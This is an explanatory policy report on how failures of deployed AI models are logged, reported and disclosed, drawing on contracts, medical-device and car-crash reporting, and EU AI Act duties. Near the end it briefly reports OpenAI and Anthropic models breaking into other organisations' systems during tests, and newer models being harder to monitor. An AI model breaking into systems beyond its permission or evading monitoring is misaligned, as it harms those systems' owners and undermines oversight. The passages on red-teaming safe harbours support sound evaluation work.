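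The hospital can partly protect itself by choosing a dated version of a model, such as OpenAI's gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, instead of whichever is newest, so that it knows which model it tested. But it still cannot see how the servers handle its requests. In August 2025, Anthropic misrouted requests from customers who had all asked for a named model, Claude Sonnet 4.

### Audits and publication

These gaps would matter less if the hospital could inspect the developer's own evidence. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI offered customers a copy of its latest independent audit reports, once a year on request. But the auditors had examined OpenAI's security policies and controls, not the quality of its models' answers, and the customer had to keep the reports confidential. Under the GDPR, a company that processes personal data on a customer's behalf must let the customer audit it. That right concerns how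 the company handles the data, so the hospital could not use it to find out how often the model gives bad advice. Anthropic's commercial terms contain no right to audit a model's performance.

Developers leave evaluation to the customer. Anthropic makes customers responsible for deciding whether the outputs suit their purpose and whether a person should review them, and it provides the service "as is". OpenAI says in its *Service terms* (2026) that nobody should use its services to diagnose or treat illness, but it sells a version of ChatGPT for health care on the condition that professionals verify the information and do not rely mainly on it. A hospital that buys this version is therefore responsible for evaluating the model, but has only its own patients' conversations as evidence.

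If the developer told the hospital in confidence how often a model missed clots, the hospital could not publish the figure. Under Anthropic's terms, the hospital could show it to an evaluator working as its adviser, but the evaluator would also have to keep it confidential. Anthropic and its customers also settle most disputes by arbitration, so a dispute over a faulty model would leave much less on the public record than if it went to trial.

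The hospital has more freedom with its own test results. Anthropic's commercial terms do not forbid customers from publishing them. OpenAI's 2025 agreement barred both parties from making "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without written permission. Read literally, that could prevent the hospital from naming OpenAI's model in a study of its own assistant, although OpenAI has long welcomed research on its API in its publication policy.

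AWS has long allowed customers to publish benchmarks of its services if they disclose everything needed to repeat the test. This rule is sensible for measuring the speed of a database, but a hospital that built a test of an AI model from patients' messages would have to disclose those messages to publish the results.

Restrictions on building rival products can also limit evaluators. Under the 2025 agreement, customers could not use outputs to develop models that competed with OpenAI's. The agreement made an exception for classifiers that the customer did not distribute. If the hospital trained a classifier to recognise dangerous answers, it could use the classifier itself but might not be able to share it with the other 99 hospitals.

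### What large buyers obtain

Large companies can negotiate better terms, and so far they seem to have used that power mainly to keep data away from developers. Anthropic designed its new storage system with more than 100 customers and a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks. The customers got control over storage, encryption keys and human review, but Anthropic's announcement mentions no right for them to see failure rates or inspect its tests. For models outside its frontier category, Google Cloud exempts customers with a negotiated Master Agreement from its logging of prompts for abuse monitoring. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists the steps smaller customers must take to reach zero retention.

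In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to write AI contracts that let them monitor and evaluate a system while it is in use, and that bar vendors from training on non-public government data without consent. In December 2025, it told agencies buying language models to obtain documents such as model cards, in which developers summarise a model's tests and limits, and a way for users to report unacceptable outputs. A veterans' hospital could therefore have a stronger claim to test results than a private one, but it would still not be entitled to the failure rates that other customers experienced.

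Not all of the standard terms for federal customers changed to match. A 2025 copy of Anthropic's terms for federal buyers kept the ban on reverse engineering and the customer's duty to evaluate outputs. Google acknowledged in its federal terms that a customer may have to comply with the Freedom of Information Act. Under the act, a journalist could request a federal agency's own tests of a Google model, but not a private hospital's. The agency could still withhold trade secrets and personal information, and the act would not cover records that only Google held.

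The European Commission has published model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI, most recently updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems follows the logging duties in the EU's AI Act and requires the supplier to cooperate with audits by the buyer or someone acting for it. The clauses are voluntary and bind only the supplier that signs them. Suppose a public hospital bought an AI assistant from a software firm that used a developer's API. The hospital could audit the firm, but the firm could show it only what the developer's contract allowed the firm to have.

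### Researchers' accounts and the proposed safe harbour

Researchers have to accept the terms for ordinary users unless a developer offers them a separate agreement. Anthropic's consumer terms of October 2025 prohibit scraping, reverse engineering and, with few exceptions, automated access without an API key. An evaluator would therefore need permission to run a script that puts 1,500 medication questions to the Claude app. The API allows automated questions, but it lacks the app's hidden instructions and filters.

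Testing safeguards is even riskier. Researchers do it by trying to bypass them, and OpenAI's 2025 business agreement prohibited customers from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". The developer can respond by closing the account, which may end the study, and it could also sue for breach of contract.

Some American researchers also feared liability under the law against circumventing digital locks, and supporters of such research asked for an exemption for testing generative AI. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend one. It found that the researchers' difficulties came largely from the companies' terms and control over accounts, which an exemption would not have changed.

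Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues had proposed a more direct remedy earlier that year, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Developers would promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and follow the rules for reporting flaws, and would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. Many technology companies already make similar legal promises to people who look for security holes, but a chatbot's misjudgment of a swollen calf is not a security hole in the usual sense. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection to academic research on model safety, though the scope remained somewhat unclear.

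The protection would make black-box testing safer for evaluators, but they would still have to ask the hospital what its patients send.

The main objection is that people who want dangerous instructions could pose as researchers. A developer often cannot tell from the messages alone whether someone is testing a safeguard or trying to defeat it, so promising never to suspend researchers' accounts would be reckless if anyone could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues accept that somebody has to vet applicants. But developers who did the vetting could favour friendly researchers over their harshest critics, so the proposal would let universities or another independent body decide who qualifies.

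## What medical devices and cars show about surveillance after sale

Contracts largely leave the hospital to find out how often its assistant fails. But the law requires makers of medical devices and cars to report certain failures after a product goes on sale, and some of those products already use AI.

*Post-market surveillance* is the systematic collection of safety data on a product after it goes on sale. In *passive* surveillance, the regulator waits for people to notice problems and report them, either voluntarily or because they are required to. In *active* surveillance, someone searches records held by many parties, whether or not anyone has complained. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does both for drugs. Doctors report suspected side effects, and the agency's Sentinel system sends questions to insurers and health systems, which search their own records and return the results.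 If people on one drug have more strokes than people on another, Sentinel can detect the difference even if no doctor suspected the drug.

### Adverse-event reports on AI devices

The FDA relies heavily on passive reports to monitor medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again. Hospitals and importers have reporting duties too, and doctors can report voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

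MAUDE contains few reports on AI devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines 823 such devices and finds 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products account for 594 of them: a machine that identifies microbes in laboratory cultures, and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. Their makers may simply report more diligently than others.

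Many of the reports lack basic information, and the gaps are larger than for medical devices in general.

| Missing from the report | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73 percent may be too high, since the paper counts 610 such reports out of 943, which is 65 percent. But every report lacks the location, and an AI device can work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients. Manufacturers often tried to get more details and failed. The glucose meter's maker, for example, recorded that the user had refused to help investigate.

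MAUDE's categories of death, injury and malfunction are unreliable as well. It has two deaths linked to these devices, both involving users of the glucose meter, but the descriptions don't indicate that the meter caused either death. When a heart scan analysis missed a patient's disease, the maker reported an injury, but its investigation later blamed a human analyst rather than the software. Conversely, a system for monitoring patients remotely has only two reports, both labelled as malfunctions, though in each it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people. Ranking devices by their number of reports would mean little, because MAUDE doesn't record how often people use each device. The glucose meter, with 275 reports, would rank far above the monitoring system.

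Many AI errors are visible only across a group of patients, a problem that better forms would not solve. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80 percent chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The device is badly wrong, but no single result proves it, because any healthy patient could be one of the 20 expected to be healthy. Similarly, a single missed clot would not prove that an assistant misses one in five. Babic and colleagues also point out that doctors may ignore a device they find useless, which nobody has to report.

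Recalls provide a rough check on how much the reports reveal. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found entries for only 77 devices. Of these, 21 (27 percent) had been recalled, compared with 22 (2.7 percent) of the other 826. A report is therefore a useful warning, but about half of the 43 recalled devices had no entry in either source. Their makers may have found the faults themselves, or the researchers' search by product name may have missed some reports.

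*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that AI devices had lower rates of reported adverse events and recalls than other devices cleared by the same route. The AI devices may be safer, or their errors may be harder to notice.

### The sepsis model that hospitals could check

Hospitals can sometimes learn much more from their own records. The best-known example involves a model for predicting sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built the model into its software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model regularly gave each inpatient a score, and a high score could alert the staff.

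*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The test measured the model's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had told customers to expect 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

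Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With an alert threshold in the range Epic recommended, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67 percent. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Many of those patients were already receiving treatment, so their doctors would have learned nothing new from the alerts.

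Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. A different threshold would have changed the numbers of alerts and missed cases, but not the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. Part of the gap between the two sets of results may come from different definitions of sepsis, but outsiders could compare those definitions only as far as Epic described its own tests.

The researchers could evaluate Epic's model without its training data or access to its internals because their hospital had each patient's score and the test results and treatment records that showed who developed sepsis. It also had the records of everyone who did not develop it, which provided the denominator. Sepsis usually became apparent during the same stay, so the prediction and the outcome were in one organisation's files. The score was a number, so the researchers could compare it with the outcome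 without having to judge the quality of written advice.

One hospital's result still applies only to that hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so it did as well as Epic had said in some tests and worse than guessing in others. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) took the same approach in two county emergency departments, with researchers from the health system that ran them.

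In November 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes as trained on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for this version, based on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. These results are much better, but they still varied widely between institutions, and most alerts were false alarms.

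The hospital with the knee patients could run a similar study on its own logs and readmissions. But patients who went elsewhere for further care would appear to have recovered, so the study would underestimate the assistant's failure rate.

### The FDA's interest in real-world performance

The FDA has begun to look beyond individual reports. In draft guidance from 2025, quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, the agency says manufacturers of AI devices "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" to detect and respond to changes. From 30 September to 1 December 2025, it sought public comments on practical ways to measure how such devices perform in real use and to detect *drift*, a gradual change in the inputs or the results. *Request for Comments* (Newberger, 2025) suggests that the agency's main concern was whether devices stay safe and effective throughout their lives.

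Neither draft guidance nor a request for comments binds manufacturers. A monitoring plan would also leave the measurements with the manufacturer unless the FDA asked to see them.

Babic and colleagues would go further and require an update every three months whenever a manufacturer had significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use. The updates would also include checks on whether similar patients get similar results. This would give the FDA information that no individual patient could report. But it would depend on the manufacturer noticing the change, and a manufacturer may not know that a hospital has started using a device on a different group of patients.

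### Crash reports without miles

A car crash is much easier to recognise than a bad prediction. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required named companies to report crashes involving driverless cars and certain driver-assistance systems. Its Standing General Order applies if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

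NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the current crash-reporting requirements. Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. They report many less serious crashes involving driverless vehicles monthly. The duty begins when a company learns of an alleged crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, so it cannot delay a report until it has verified the facts.

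Some car companies may never learn that one of their cars has crashed. A driverless taxi company monitors its own fleet, but most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners and may not transmit crash data. NHTSA has warned that the manufacturer may not know about a crash in such a car unless the owner contacts it. A company whose cars have better data connections could learn of more crashes and therefore appear to make more dangerous cars.

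The larger gap is that the order doesn't require manufacturers to report mileage. When NHTSA first published the crash data in 2022, it said that manufacturers held the figures for miles driven and vehicles in use but did not report them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, has argued that the missing context limits the usefulness of the crash data, though its members could supply much of that context.

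In 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports. In May, NHTSA left the order unchanged for now, calling it "an early-warning mechanism" for defects rather than a programme for comparing crash rates. That is a reasonable defence, because a single report can reveal a dangerous defect even without mileage data. But NHTSA cannot tell from the reports alone whether a company's cars are becoming safer.

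The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) shows how much work it takes to compare driverless cars' crashes with those of ordinary drivers. The researchers began with 1,692 reports on driverless technology from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing those that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or involved a car under manual control left 736. They then read the descriptions to decide which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, but companies had redacted nearly all the descriptions at least in part, and some in full.

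That left 159 crashes, of which 89 involved Waymo, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies. Only Waymo published the miles its cars had driven without a human at the wheel, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that without the other companies' mileage, nobody can say how often their cars crash. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 percent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

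California has gone further than the federal government. For years it required companies testing self-driving cars to report the miles driven and the number of *disengagements*, when a car gave up control or its human driver took over. The reports were a poor measure of safety, because a cautious company could tell its drivers to take over more often and so report more disengagements. They also did not cover cars in commercial service under a deployment permit, the use that mattered most to passengers.

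California rules that took effect on 28 April 2026 require companies to report mileage from deployed autonomous cars every three months and from test cars every month (California DMV, *AV Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The first quarterly reports are due by 30 September. Companies must also report when a deployed driverless car becomes stuck and when a car brakes hard during tests. If the state publishes the mileage by company, outsiders will be able to calculate incident rates per mile in California without relying on companies to volunteer the mileage.

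### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo publishes a much larger comparison than the IIHS does, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

Outsiders can check Waymo's crash count. Waymo takes the count from its reports to NHTSA and lists the report numbers, so anyone can look them up. A company that left an injury crash out of its reports would also risk a federal investigation. Waymo supplies the mileage itself and publishes it voluntarily.

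An error in the mileage could hardly explain the whole difference. Waymo's rate implies about 182 injury crashes. To have the same crash rate as the human drivers, its cars would have to have driven only about 48 million miles, less than a fifth of the published total. Even readers who distrust Waymo can therefore accept that its cars had fewer injury crashes per mile than the human drivers. But a 10 percent error in the mileage could hide whether this year's software was 10 percent worse than last year's.

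The estimate for human drivers is more open to dispute. Waymo raises it to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74 percent. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous. This is better than comparing a busy city centre with quiet suburbs, but it makes the result depend on a model of local risk as well as on counts.

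The IIHS study used different methods and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. But it had to use Waymo's mileage, so the agreement supports Waymo's treatment of the crashes more than its mileage figures. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. A crash involving an empty car has fewer people to injure, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in the driving.

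Lin and colleagues use Waymo as an example of an operator that has the fullest evidence and an interest in the result. Publishing the mileage and the report numbers greatly reduces this problem, and the IIHS could repeat much of the work. It could not do so for Cruise because it had data on Cruise's crashes but not its mileage.

### Cruise's missing seconds

Cruise, which General Motors owned, had a more serious problem with disclosure. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

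Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. In its suspension order of 24 October, the department said that the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention the later movement. The department learned of it from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Later, a law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators and rely on it without explanation, but that a poor internet connection had interfered. Nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging aloud.

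Cruise's early written reports under the Standing General Order also left out the dragging. Under a consent order that NHTSA announced in September 2024, the company paid a $1.5 million penalty for the omission and had to tell the agency how many vehicles it operated and how many miles they drove, which NHTSA does not require of every company. In November, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

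One encouraging part of the episode is that regulators got the full video within weeks. They knew there had been a crash and which company had the recording, and they could suspend its permits. But a reader of the first reports would have had no reason to ask about the extra 20 feet. If the first impact alone had caused all the woman's injuries, even her medical records might not have revealed the omission.

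### Tesla's crash data

The evidence in the Tesla case came out because another copy of it existed. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its driver-assistance system Autopilot switched on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone and had his foot on the accelerator. The victims' side sued Tesla in federal court in Miami (*Benavides v. Tesla*).

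The plaintiffs wanted the record of what the car's cameras and software had detected before the crash. Tesla said it did not have it. The plaintiffs' expert recovered data from the car's computer showing that the car had sent a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and then deleted its local copy. Tesla later found the file on its servers. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding it, but Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not meant to conceal anything.

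On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla one third responsible for the crash and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. The claims concerned Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings rather than its handling of the data, so the verdict does not settle whether the company withheld the file on purpose. Getting the evidence before a jury took more than six years and a forensic expert. Most people harmed by a product could not afford that, and there would have been nothing to examine if the car had been scrapped.

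### What would work for a general-purpose model

Crash-reporting rules would be fairly easy to adapt for the harms that people notice. A rule could give a developer five days to report any allegation, from any source, that its model contributed to a death. As with cars, the developer would have to report it before deciding whether it was true. The Cruise case suggests that the rule should specify which records to preserve and hand over, since a summary can leave out the most important part.

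Developers could also publish a denominator more easily than carmakers, because their servers already count requests. But a message is a less useful unit than a mile. Any two sets of a million miles driven in Phoenix are roughly comparable, while a million messages could be requests for recipes or questions about chest pain, so developers would have to break the count down by type of use.

The obvious comparison for Waymo's cars is human drivers. A chatbot that answers medical questions could be replacing a nurse, a web search or no advice at all, and few people record the results of those alternatives. The hospital might compare its assistant with its old telephone line if it had recorded the calls, but OpenAI could not do the same for everyone who asks ChatGPT about a sore leg.

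The device rules are harder to apply to general-purpose models. They define a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended. That works for a sepsis model, which has a clear intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, including some its developer tells customers to avoid. If a patient with a blood clot gets false reassurance from the model, the developer can say it never intended the model to diagnose anyone. A regulator would therefore have to define the failures itself, at least for the uses it cares about most.

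Chatbots also lack the physical evidence that helped in Florida. Once the developer deletes a model's hidden reasoning, an expert has no wreck to recover it from. A duty to preserve records after a complaint would help only if the complaint arrived before the records were due to be deleted.

The main difficulty is still that somebody has to notice the harm. A crash sets off sensors, leaves damage and often brings the police, but people may never connect a poor investment or the end of a friendship with a chatbot's advice. An active search of admissions across the region could find the missed blood clots, much as Sentinel looks for strokes, and banks could perhaps do something similar with loans. If someone spends months at home talking to a chatbot that confirms a delusion, there may be no hospital record, and the transcript may be the only evidence that anything went wrong.

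## What European law makes companies record and hand over

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, applies product-safety methods to software. Makers of systems it classifies as *high-risk* must build in automatic logging, monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026, before these duties took effect.

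Suppose the hospital is in Europe and bought its assistant from a software firm that built it on a developer's model. Under the Act, the firm is the *provider* of the assistant because it sells the product under its own name, and the hospital is the *deployer*. The developer is the provider of a general-purpose model and has different duties.

Whether the assistant is high-risk depends on its purpose. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes sorting emergency patients by urgency. An assistant that advises patients about symptoms would probably be a medical device, and AI devices that need approval from an outside body are high-risk too. A general chatbot that a patient consults at home would probably be neither an emergency triage tool nor a medical device, especially if its terms rule out medical use.

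### Who keeps the logs

*Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be able to automatically record events relevant to spotting risks and to monitoring by the provider and the deployer, throughout the system's life. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The firm therefore has to decide what the hospital's assistant should record. A log of times and error codes would be useless for checking the advice about the swollen calf, but the article doesn't expressly require the firm to log the conversation.

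*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs with inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are insufficient when people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight rather than a single bad output. For instance, if a nurse approved an AI assistant's replies without reading them, the log might show only that she approved them.

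Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* set out the duties of the firm and the hospital, respectively, to keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Data protection law can change the period. Six months would be long enough even if the hospital took six weeks to connect the clot with the assistant's reply. But neither article applies to the developer as the supplier of the model, so it could delete its records after 30 days. The firm and the hospital also could not keep raw reasoning that the developer never sent them.

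The firm can try to get more from the developer by contract. The Act requires them to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the firm needs to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, explicitly added AI models to this rule and allowed fines for breaking it. The firm and the developer still have to agree on what the firm needs, and a small firm may have little power to change a large developer's standard terms.

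The hospital would be worse off if it turned a general chatbot into a triage tool itself. It would become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to share documentation and known failures, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. OpenAI's terms, which tell customers not to use its services for diagnosis, might be enough to remove that duty.

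### Whether the hospital has to share its data

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the firm to actively and systematically collect and analyse relevant data on how the assistant performs throughout its life. These data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. The firm must therefore collect the hospital's data, but this article does not require the hospital to supply them.

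Article 26 goes a little further by requiring the hospital to monitor the assistant on the basis of the firm's instructions and, "where relevant", to inform the firm in accordance with Article 72. But it doesn't specify how often the hospital must report or whether it must send transcripts, and Article 72 refers only to data that deployers such as the hospital "may" provide. The hospital has a definite duty to report only when something goes wrong. If it has reason to think that the assistant presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the firm and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the assistant. It must report a serious incident immediately.

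The firm could require reports through a clause in the sales contract, which would be safer than putting a reporting schedule in its instructions. The hospital has to follow the instructions, but it is doubtful whether that duty includes sending patients' records back to the seller. The hospital would also need a basis in data protection law for sending them.

If the firm had 50 hospital customers, it could estimate the assistant's failure rate from their transcripts and readmissions. Without such a clause, each hospital could reasonably send nothing until it knew of a serious problem. The firm would then have a few bad cases but no total to compare them with, much like the FDA with its reports on medical devices.

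The Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for providers' monitoring plans by February 2026. The amendment replaced that with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. The preamble calls the template voluntary and says that removing the binding version gives providers more flexibility. The guidance could still explain what hospitals should normally share, but could not create a new duty to share it.

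### Reports of serious incidents

A *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to report it to the authorities of the country where it happened. The table compares the reporting deadlines with those in the Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models.

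| Incident | High-risk systems, Article 73 | Most capable general-purpose models, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits, because Article 73 requires the provider to report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or that a causal link is reasonably likely. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. It can file an incomplete report at first, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation.

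Even so, someone has to connect the harm to the assistant. Unlike the American crash-reporting rules, Article 73 gives the provider some room to investigate an allegation before reporting it. The hospital that admitted the patient with the clot has no duty under the article, because it never used the assistant.

If the assistant is a medical device, the AI Act doesn't require a report of the clot. For such devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, and injuries fall under the EU's medical device rules, which have their own reporting system. This avoids duplicate reports, but anyone who wanted to count injuries involving AI in Europe would have to combine reports from both systems.

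### What authorities can demand

Once the duties apply, a national authority can ask the firm for its documentation, the logs under its control and the data it used to train and test the system. It can also demand the source code if other ways of checking the system have proved insufficient. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can see such material too, but under the amendment they must request it from the supervising authority.

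The amendment gave stronger powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office now also supervises most AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, such as the ChatGPT and Claude apps. Medical devices are an exception, so a national authority would supervise the hospital's assistant.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order access and explanations, inspect premises in the EU, copy records and appoint independent experts. A company may decline a simple request for information, but any answer it gives must be correct. If the office demands the information by formal decision, the company must comply or face fines and daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover.

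The most useful new power for preserving deployment evidence may be ordering a company to keep data. Without such an order, routine deletion could destroy evidence during an investigation, though the order can't recover data the developer has already deleted. The AI Office could also appoint an independent expert to examine records that a developer would never show an ordinary researcher, but it can use what it collects this way only to enforce the AI Act.

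### When the rules start to apply

The high-risk duties do not yet apply to the hospital's assistant. The amendment postponed the rules on logs and the duties of deployers because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

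Articles 72 and 73, which the amendment did not postpone, have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start on the later dates, so in practice there are no high-risk systems to monitor or report on until December 2027.

Older products have a further exemption. If the firm put its assistant on the market before the relevant date, the rules would apply only after a significant change to its design. Selling more copies of the same design would not count. The Act does not specify whether replacing the underlying model would count, which matters a great deal for products whose developers retire models every year or two. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

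By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where existing product law provides equal protection and can replace some of the AI Act's requirements. It may limit the logging duties for medical devices on this basis.

### What developers owe under the Code of Practice

The rules for general-purpose models took effect earlier, in August 2025. They require developers to prepare documentation for the authorities and for firms that build on their models. The documentation for those firms covers matters such as the model's design, permitted uses and technical requirements, but it need not include how often the model fails in use.

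Developers of the most capable models, those with *systemic risk*, must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can do this. A developer that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission, but Meta refused in 2025.

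Signatories promise to monitor their models after release for signs that a systemic risk has become unacceptable. The Code suggests collecting users' feedback, watching public forums for patterns of misuse, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Anthropic's Clio analyses logs in this way. The Code doesn't require any of these methods, so a developer could choose others and leave its logs largely unexamined.

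Signatories make more specific promises to independent evaluators. Unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, a signatory must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. It must also give them the model's raw reasoning, if available, and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory publishes its criteria for selecting evaluators and may choose different evaluators for each kind of access.

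The Code also contains much of the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. A signatory may not retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for their tests or for publishing the results, provided the evaluators follow rules such as not misusing users' data and reporting vulnerabilities responsibly. The signatory can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

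An evaluator with access to a model's raw reasoning could investigate failures that its answers don't show, such as omitting doubts that appear in the reasoning. But the Code doesn't entitle the evaluator to real conversations or to figures on what people ask, so the evaluator still couldn't measure how often the model fails in use.

The AI Office gets somewhat more through developers' incident reports, which should describe the chain of events, the model's role and the outputs that contributed to the harm. The reports should also include relevant patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. They go to the authorities rather than the public. Signatories keep their incident documentation for at least five years, far longer than they keep most transcripts.

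Everyday medical errors are mostly outside the Code's main concerns, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A death caused by bad medical advice could still be a serious incident, but the developer would first have to learn of it, probably from the firm or the hospital.

### How the Commission has used its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require safeguards, and restrict or recall the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can evaluate models before their release. Developers can be fined for refusing access for an evaluation. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

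The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which developers explain their practices and the AI Office asks for improvements. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, including one for firms that build on general-purpose models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). If the developer withheld documentation it owed the hospital's software firm, the firm could report it through that channel.

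The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

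In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She was speaking after OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies had published or volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

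*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked the two companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Outsiders could not establish even the number of incidents for themselves, and evidently the Commission could not either.

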